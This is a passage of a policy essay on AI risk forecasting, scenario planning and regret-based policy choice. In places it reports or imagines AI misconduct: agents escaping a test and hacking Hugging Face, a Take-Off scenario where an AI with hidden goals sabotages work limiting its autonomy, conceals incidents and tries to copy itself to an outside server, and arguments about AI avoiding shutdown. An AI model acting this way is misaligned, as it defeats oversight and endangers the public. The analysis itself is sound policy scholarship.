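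Members of the AI 2027 group keep asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. The two decline to write a scenario because they think the exercise makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They also find social effects much harder to predict than technical progress. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", one of the harms linked to chatbots that flatter their users. Many people had predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They would rather measure the present, and planned to build an early-warning system that detects when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Measuring the present avoids the false confidence of a detailed story, but it gives planners no deadline to work back from.

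### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, which could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling some models.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse, they rely instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

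They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it has of three features:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, rather than harm that has happened.
- Its burden falls on people who did not cause the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
- Officials impose it by decree or emergency power instead of the normal legislative process.

A presidential order banning a model's release because terrorists might use it would have all three features. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each one.

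They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive, but governments could partly enforce it because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up with the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to control open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat these controls all at once.

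Resilience means relying on many separate defences. Software engineers have long used automated tools that find security flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals, but defenders have benefited more because they have fuller access to the systems they protect. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

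Plan A would presumably reply that advanced chips are AI's equivalent of uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor think export controls on chips do little to stop dangerous abilities spreading, since open models are only months behind. That is a good argument against one country's export controls, but a weaker one against a treaty under which the United States and China audit nearly every chip. Such a treaty would, however, be among the most extraordinary interventions possible.

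Resilience has two weak points. It depends on many public bodies doing ordinary work well, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this and has achieved little so far. It also assumes that society survives the failure and can recover. For superintelligence, they argue instead that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Kokotajlo and MIRI would reject that claim, so anyone who shares their view of AI has little reason to think resilience is enough.

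The two computer scientists are least certain about automated AI research. They wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. In a later comment on a chart of Anthropic's progress, Narayanan still doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. But he thinks people could lose control if AI ran the entire process of building its successor, and he thinks regulating that closed loop would be better than limiting computing power. One of Amodei's proposals addresses the same loop by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train the next.

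Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, presents mixed evidence on how close that loop is. METR, which evaluates AI models, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, though much of its data is private. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each advance costs more research money than the last, which makes a runaway process less likely.

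### Growth and regulatory capture

Accelerationists object to catastrophe stories because caution delays the benefits of technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. On this view, delaying AI also delays cures for disease and a way out of poverty. A planner should count that harm, which would be large under Plan A's decade-long delay. But Andreessen offers little reason to think the feared catastrophe can't happen. Oldenburg and Papyshev say the manifesto treats worries about safety and inequality as ideological or irrational.

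Some American officials shared this impatience. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

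Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, repeated the charge after the companies' proposals of 30 November 2026. Besides the waiting period, Amodei wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's objection that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such measures and small ones can't. A hypothetical $5 million audit would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it might force a start-up with $10 million to close.

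How strong this objection is depends on which companies the rules cover. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already answered it in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies. If only those companies have to pay for audits, the start-up avoids the expense. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards, and an exemption for small companies might let those through.

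Sacks proposed an alternative in September, after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down without asking permission. He argued that the two companies dominate the frontier and that nobody is stopping them. He added that they have every reason to be careful, because they would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. Europe has also taken up liability, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict rules take effect there on 9 December.

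Liability suits the harms that critical scholars care about, where a victim can sue, but it does much less about a catastrophe that leaves no working courts. Voluntary restraint has a problem too. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks himself warns that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development. He may see a voluntary slowdown as milder than a pause, but a Chinese competitor would gain from either.

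Even if Sacks is right about the companies' motives, their story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. The motives are also less clear than he suggests. Amodei said Anthropic was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks, which puts it at a disadvantage when its American rivals are only a few months apart. It is also odd that critical scholars and Sacks both accuse the companies of profiting from fear but worry about opposite results. *Nature*'s editors thought the stories would weaken regulation, while Sacks thinks they will produce too much of it.

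Not all accelerationists oppose a slowdown. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for one with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text each from people who fear extinction, accelerationists and critical scholars. They chose MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy, and read them for four things:

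| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Human extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control AI | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who should shape society | Experts and international bodies | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that technology affects |
| Science and technology | May escape human control | Solve every material problem | Are political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
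| Room for human choice | A brief chance for a global agreement | Individuals building freely | Collective action from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without global controls, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality without grassroots pressure. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism and think it keeps governments from seeing other options.

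"Determinism" may be too strong a word. Someone who says a house will burn down unless the owner fixes the wiring isn't denying that the owner has a choice. The word fits DAIR least well, since DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that AI's path is inevitable. The more useful finding is that each text offers only one way to avoid disaster. A planner who relied on any of them would compare a single policy with disaster, and wouldn't learn whether a less demanding one might be enough.

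Three texts can show that these arguments share a structure, but not what most members of each camp believe. Manifestos probably exaggerate, because their writers want to rally supporters. The texts also can't show that the stories changed any law. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy, such as a 2023 US executive order that treated the computing power used in training as a measure of danger. They say they don't know how the ideas reached officials, and suggest interviews to find out.

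Oldenburg and Papyshev propose what they call pragmatic governance. Officials would keep a public record of what AI systems do to people, try out policies on a small scale and revise them as results come in. They would treat a catastrophe story as a hypothesis to test rather than a foundation for policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer the worry that this would be too slow by pointing to South Korea's response to Covid, where officials brought in testing and contact tracing quickly and kept adjusting them.

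Kokotajlo raises the harder objection that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends everything. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to nuclear power, where the American regulator updates its rules after accidents and also models accidents that have never happened. They add that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. But they concede that people survived nuclear accidents and could learn from them, and leave open whether the comparison holds.

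### From some power to total power

A philosophical objection goes to the reasoning inside the stories. Many of them depend on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the assumption that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it runs together three claims of increasing strength:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
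2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only the weaker ones. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a takeover has to show that an AI would care so little about people that it would accept their ruin in order to gain power.

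One common argument for this is that training gives AI the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that it often does, to some degree. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it hoarded keys and ignored the chests. Wrong goals can also be harmless, as they would be in an AI that slightly overvalued green tea. He argues that modern language models understand human values far better than those simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

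Other researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. In the best-known attempt, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) counted the ways an agent could value different outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among four others. If all five outcomes have different values, shutdown is best in only a fifth of the possible ways to assign those values. So most possible agents would avoid being shut down.

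Thorstad makes three objections to this:

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. It explains why a hostile AI would be hard to stop, but not why it would be hostile.
- The same counting leads to a silly result. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown outcome with a huge set of harmless ones that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. Most shufflings would now favour counting sheep. If a clever agent would see that the sheep are all much alike, then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what it would do.
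- Counting possible values says little about which values training will produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to rob her.

These objections show a gap in the argument, but they don't show that advanced AI would be safe. Thorstad concludes that policymakers' level of concern needs a stronger argument than it has. Price would say that Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Their positions are closer if more burdensome policies need stronger arguments. The gap would then count heavily against a worldwide halt and hardly at all against emergency planning.

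GPT-4o's refusal is also weak evidence, because it shows how a model responds in conversation, not how it acts when it has a task to finish. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known attack that AI agents designed and carried out themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models have since found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

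Critics can no longer call the early steps of the catastrophe story speculative, because in 2026 AI agents escaped a test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Officials can use this recorded case to plan for the next such attack, much as they plan for fraud. But the agents broke in for the sake of a test they were taking. Planners still have only the argument that Thorstad disputes to support the claim that an AI would go on to seek permanent control over humanity.

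## The case for testing policies against several futures

A ministry has to write its budget while Kokotajlo and Narayanan still disagree about how fast AI will change the world. Some planners respond with scenario planning. They write several different futures rather than search for the right one, test each proposed policy in all of them, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in each. This covers a wider variety of futures than scenario scrutiny, which follows one policy through one story at a time, but in somewhat less detail.

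### Why no single story deserves the plan

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, considers whether AI experts or skilled forecasters could identify the right story. AI experts know the technology, but they disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of them and found that their answers shifted with the wording of the questions. Skilled forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before, which nobody can do for a transition to superintelligence. According to one analysis, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. Another analysis, of different questions, rated their performance higher but also found that AI is harder to forecast than many other subjects.

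A larger test began in 2022, when 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of prediction) spent months debating threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have since resolved. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to progress faster than they did, so they didn't underestimate progress in every technology.

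Planners can't fix the forecasts by listening only to the most accurate people, because in the same tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction risk. The group's median forecasts were clearly better than a typical participant's, so forecasts carry some information, but not enough to justify basing a whole plan on one story.

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and that the evidence ruled out none of the four. That evidence ran only to October 2025. AI has since advanced well past the level at which it stalls in the first scenario, so planners can already drop that one. The other three still range from a useful assistant to a machine that matches or outperforms people at nearly all mental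 work.

### How British officials built five futures

Officials and more than 70 experts produced the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in a hurry, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Government Office for Science has since set out how they did it:

1. They listed the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly and whose outcome nobody knows. They settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate.
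2. They drew an axis for each one, running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On the access axis, for example, a few companies control the best systems at one end, and almost anyone can use them at the other.
3. They combined the ends of the axes. Five axes with two ends each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible futures.
4. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Checking pairs saves a lot of work, because each impossible pair removes eight of the 32 futures at once.
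5. Experts voted for the five most diverse and informative futures, and the officials wrote a full narrative for each.

The five scenarios are tests for policies. The experts did not vote for the most likely futures, and the officials left out any that was largely benign because they wanted every scenario to contain problems for policymakers to solve. A reader who takes the five as a sample of likely futures will therefore be too pessimistic.

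### The June 2026 update

The office's new version has six critical uncertainties, because reviewers pointed out that how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to jobs. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis. The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The narratives give these scores, though a few of the accompanying charts differ slightly:

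| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI. Defences mostly keep up with attackers in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and criminals and hostile states run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI capability as each other, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. Comparing the scenarios in each pair shows planners how much outcomes depend on things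 other than the pace of AI progress.

Take-Off has no such partner. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training, quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and controls critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the people in charge are in an arms race and dismiss the concerns. The 2023 set had two futures with AI this capable, one with good safety and one with poor safety, but the office has since merged them. A policy that fails in Take-Off might fail because the AI is so powerful or because the great powers distrust each other, and no other future in the set would help planners tell which. The set has nothing like Plan A, in which very powerful AI arrives under a US–China agreement.

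Besides giving no likelihoods, the office leaves out any new UK government policy, so that officials can add their own and see what changes. This omission makes the scenarios good for testing policies but poor as forecasts, since the office called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the US government draws the leading AI companies into a public–private partnership and controls who may use their best systems.

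### Nine questions, and fifteen million combinations

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each. They range from Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits, through Big AI, Diplomacy and Arms Race to Take-off. Plateau's two endings share the same events until mid-2027, when the leading company finishes one last enormous training run. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people carry on using cheap and helpful tools. In the other, the model works, a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download, and by December a group of researchers has stripped out the rival model's safeguards and automated hacking follows.

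The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and set aside those that were mainly causes or consequences of others, such as chip shortages and job losses. That left nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether America's leading developer is less than a year ahead of China's. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers, each describing a different future. The researchers discarded every future containing a pair or triplet of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then sorted the rest into about ten groups.

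Some of those cuts are debatable. The researchers ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority. Britain's Open Frontier comes close to that future, with slow progress in AI, escalating cyberwarfare and a world divided into American and Chinese blocs. They also left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which they considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers. The share of endings that go badly therefore can't be used to judge how likely a bad ending is.

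Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a computer for more of the work. They described the future along 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to rate each condition separately, rather than whole combinations, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120. A clustering algorithm sorted these pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario around each group. The scenarios range from Balancing Act, the mildest, in which advanced AI is more than 40 years away, to Emergence, the most severe, in which it arrives suddenly within 20 years, during an arms race.

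This method is less objective than it looks, because whoever runs the algorithm chooses how many groups it produces. Averaging two likelihoods also doesn't give the chance that both conditions hold, since two conditions that are each 50% likely might seldom or never occur together. Nor do two pairs with similar scores necessarily belong to the same future. Unlike the British and European teams, Kilian and colleagues rate the likelihood of their scenarios, and they judge Emergence somewhat unlikely. But Convergence Analysis points out that predictions from these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts behind them, which is a problem for a method meant to cope with experts' unreliability.

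All three teams ended with a handful of futures because readers can't absorb hundreds, and each relied mostly on human judgement to narrow them down. The alternative is to examine each factor separately. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether EU competition law would still work as AI advances. They took this approach because their factors allowed 486 combinations. This is manageable but misses interactions between factors. For example, the early arrival of powerful AI might be welcome if it turns out to be easy to control, but disastrous if it doesn't.

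### What counts as success

A planner testing a policy in a scenario has to know what she wants the policy to achieve there. Convergence Analysis recommends pairing threat models with "theories of victory", which describe how people avoid a catastrophe. Plan A and MIRI's proposal to halt AI development are both theories of victory. Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful than threat models, because it is easier to design a policy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. However, researchers have published far fewer theories of victory than threat models.

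A good theory of victory should be plausible, tell people what to do, and last. Even a constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century. If the annual risk started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth every year, the total would be about 18%. A treaty that only holds the risk steady may therefore be worth having mainly because it gives people time to find something better.

### Putting one policy through five futures

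The Government Office for Science tells officials to take a plan into each scenario, ask whether it still works, and note where it fails. Suppose that the ministry proposes a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Tried against the British scenarios, it might do as follows:

- In Slow Burn, it works. AI agents delete documents or fall under a hacker's control, companies report this, and other companies fix the same weakness.
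- In Open Frontier, it misses much of the harm, because criminals are running models they downloaded and no company is watching.
- In Augmented Growth, it is probably at its most useful, since incidents are what drive progress on safety in that story.
- In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and Britain has little leverage to make them comply.
- In Take-Off, it could do harm. The AI hides its misbehaviour, the few incidents look unrelated and every fix appears to work, so the reports reassure officials when they should be alarmed.

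Officials can then revise the law. They might require victims of attacks, such as hospitals and banks, to report too, which would help in Open Frontier. They might negotiate access to American companies' records before those companies become so dominant. For Take-Off, they would need something besides incident reports, such as independent tests of what a model can do. The office suggests separating changes a department can make now from those that depend on other people, and prioritizing changes that help in more than one scenario.

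The office also recommends "backcasting", in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Kokotajlo's group works backwards from a disaster instead.

### A worked example of regret

A stress test like this shows where a policy fails but doesn't show which policy to choose. To decide, planners can compare each policy's regret, which is the gap between its result in a given future and the best result that any available policy would have had there. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that requires no probabilities.

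The ministry might compare three policies. It could wait, it could introduce incident reporting and hire more technical staff ("state capacity"), or it could cap the computing power that companies may use to train a model. The losses in this table are invented. Each combines the cost of a policy with the harm it fails to prevent, and lower is better:

| Policy | Slowed progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst regret | Worst regret without take-off |
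|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Incident reporting and state capacity | 2 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 2 |
| Cap on training | 12 | 14 | 30 | 12 | 12 |

In a take-off, the cap has the smallest loss, at 30. Reporting loses 70, so its regret is 40, and waiting has a regret of 70. The cap's largest regret is 12, in the slowed future, where it loses 12 and waiting loses nothing. Under Savage's rule, the cap is therefore the best choice by a wide margin.

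If the ministry leaves out take-off as too far-fetched, the worst regrets become 10, 2 and 12. Reporting then ranks first and the cap last, although none of the losses has changed. Officials can also shift the result toward the cap. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Dropping the slowed future from the table cuts the cap's worst regret from 12 to 4 and further strengthens the case for it.

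Probabilities matter just as much. Suppose the ministry thinks slowed and continued progress are equally likely, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss. If the chance of take-off is *p*, reporting has an expected loss of 6 + 64*p* and the cap has one of 13 + 17*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 7/47, or about 15%. At 10%, reporting is better, with an expected loss of 12.4 compared with 14.7 for the cap. At 20%, the cap is better, with an expected loss of 16.4 compared with 18.8 for reporting.

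Informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that line. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that human-level AI exists. A ministry that used either figure would choose reporting, though such a declaration isn't quite the same as take-off. But the same forecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and Kokotajlo expects fully automated AI research around the end of 2028.

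The losses can also be disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on AI work for long. If a leaky cap would lose 60 in a take-off instead of 30, reporting would have the smaller worst regret, 10 against 12, and the cap would have the lower expected loss only if the chance of take-off exceeded about 41%.

The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are included and on their probabilities, which the British, European and OECD teams chose not to give. The Government Office for Science argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods and decided to concentrate on helping policymakers understand each path. However, officials who accept the losses in the table and pick reporting because it has the lowest expected loss are implicitly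 assuming that the chance of take-off is below 15%. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

Robust decision making lets planners postpone that judgement until they know how much depends on it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out the method. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and a computer model of the problem. They run the model with hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions in which the strategy has high regret, revise it to cope with them, and run the model again. The important scenarios are the conditions found to make the plan fail, so experts don't have to vote for scenarios at the start.

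The analysts ask about likelihood only after this. The ministry's officials then need only agree on whether the chance of take-off is above or below 15%, so someone who puts it at 30% and someone who puts it at 80% can support the same policy.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to water supply, where planners have decades of rainfall records and tested models of rivers. No widely trusted model predicts how a cap on training would change the behaviour of companies, China or an AI system. Planners could still vary the numbers in a rough table like the ministry's, which is better than presenting a single set of guesses as the answer.

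A related approach lets planners change course. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues developed it for water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. Suppose a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise. Planners don't need to know whether the sea will reach that level in 2060 or 2100, as long as they monitor it, keep the land behind the dike free for the next measure, and start building early enough. They also map the possible sequences of measures to see which early choices would close off later ones.

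The ministry could similarly introduce incident reporting now, pass the law for a cap and build the means of enforcing it, but switch the cap on only if a trigger shows that take-off is beginning. Suppose this staged plan loses 4 in the slowed future, 11 in the continued one and 38 in a take-off. Its worst regret is 8, lower than the immediate cap's 12. It also has the lowest expected loss of all four policies whenever the chance of take-off is between about 5% and 40%, so people who disagree a great deal about the future could accept it.

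The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept changing. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worries that the act could lock institutions into rules that don't match how AI develops. The think tank wants governments to be able to revise policies quickly and to pair their scenarios with specific, quantified projections.

### Too weak where it matters

Someone who plans backwards from a catastrophe will object that a policy acceptable in every future is likely to be too weak in the one where the catastrophe threatens. Strong measures are expensive and look wasteful in any scenario where the danger never arrives, so officials who insist on a plan that nobody would regret will end up with only mild ones. The first British exercise gives this objection some support. The Government Office for Science identified three areas in which action looked sensible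 across its scenarios, which were reducing bias, teaching people to use AI safely, and closer international collaboration. The first two would do little about an AI system that was resisting human control, and the third might do a lot or nothing, depending on what countries agreed.

The objection is fair against planners who count scenarios like votes and approve a policy that succeeds in four futures out of five. It is much weaker against planners who compare regrets. In the ministry's table, Savage's rule selects the cap, the most restrictive policy, because the other two do so badly in a take-off. The rule can even lead to too much caution, since adding a sufficiently terrible future to the table can make almost any precaution look justified, however unlikely that future is. This is another reason to ask about probabilities eventually.

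The staged plan is a better answer to the objection, but only if the trigger works in time. With the ministry's numbers, the plan has a lower worst regret than an immediate cap as long as it loses less than 42 in a take-off. If officials notice the take-off so late that the loss reaches 60, the plan's worst regret rises to 30, and they would have done better to impose the cap at the start. Britain's Take-Off scenario shows how that could happen, since the AI in it conceals the incidents that officials would be counting. A trigger based on what AI systems can do, or on how much they are speeding up AI research, would be harder for them to evade than one based on their misbehaviour.

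## The case for measures that help on both horizons

An official who can't choose between the complaints team and the emergency team could look for measures that help with both fraud and loss of control. Supporters of such measures make two arguments, either of which could hold even if the other failed. The causal argument is that present harms can build into much larger ones, so reducing them now also lowers the long-term risk. The political argument is that people who disagree about which harms matter most can still back the same law.

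### How small harms could add up

Most stories about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to thrive) involve one overwhelming event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative version, many AI systems, none of them necessarily powerful enough to threaten humanity alone, cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually a further shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

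Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

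One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives Covid as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid does show that a shock can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years, and it is much harder to believe that the damage would be permanent.

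Decisive and accumulative risks call for different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She wants governments to do both. But she doesn't say how to set the critical thresholds, so the regulators might collect data for years without knowing when to warn of danger.

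She also accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. The grandmother's loss to voice-cloning fraud involved AI, but it becomes a long-term priority only if someone shows how that kind of harm would lead to lasting damage.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, work out the story of gradual loss of influence for the economy, culture and government. People have influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments can't function without them. One chain in the argument starts with job losses:

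1. Companies replace workers with AI.
2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, and the government gets more of its revenue from AI profits.
3. The government depends less on its citizens as workers and taxpayers.
4. It has less reason to give them a say or protect their interests.
5. Citizens lose the power to change course, and the loss becomes permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a state that lives off oil revenue and can afford to ignore its people.

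Even the early steps are less certain than they look. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which people who lose their jobs can't afford to survive. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, workers' share of national income is above the level that would maximise wages. New technology could therefore shrink that share and still make workers better off, at least in the competitive economy the estimate assumes. Higher wages wouldn't necessarily protect people's political influence, though, and the same paper warns of dangers to democracy if workers own little of the capital.

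Some historical evidence suggests that rulers share power with people they need. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites extended the vote. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. Industrialists also came to need educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. The popular theory that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens has much weaker support.

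Citizens may keep the vote even after rulers stop needing them. The United States ended the draft in 1973 without taking away anyone's vote, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He recalls US presidential candidate Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, but those people could still vote.

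The last step in the chain is the weakest, from a government that needs its citizens less to citizens who can't do anything about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society in their stories slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk allows for partial recoveries, but the general point is good. Americans are already resisting AI, and fairly quickly. According to IFP, local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

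Resistance might get harder as the chain advances. In a podcast interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the guest argues that losing economic power itself weakens people's ability to resist. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes other protections, including civil society, the rule of law and well-organised political parties. A court can still overrule a minister when most people are out of work, but the ruling only protects them if the minister obeys it.

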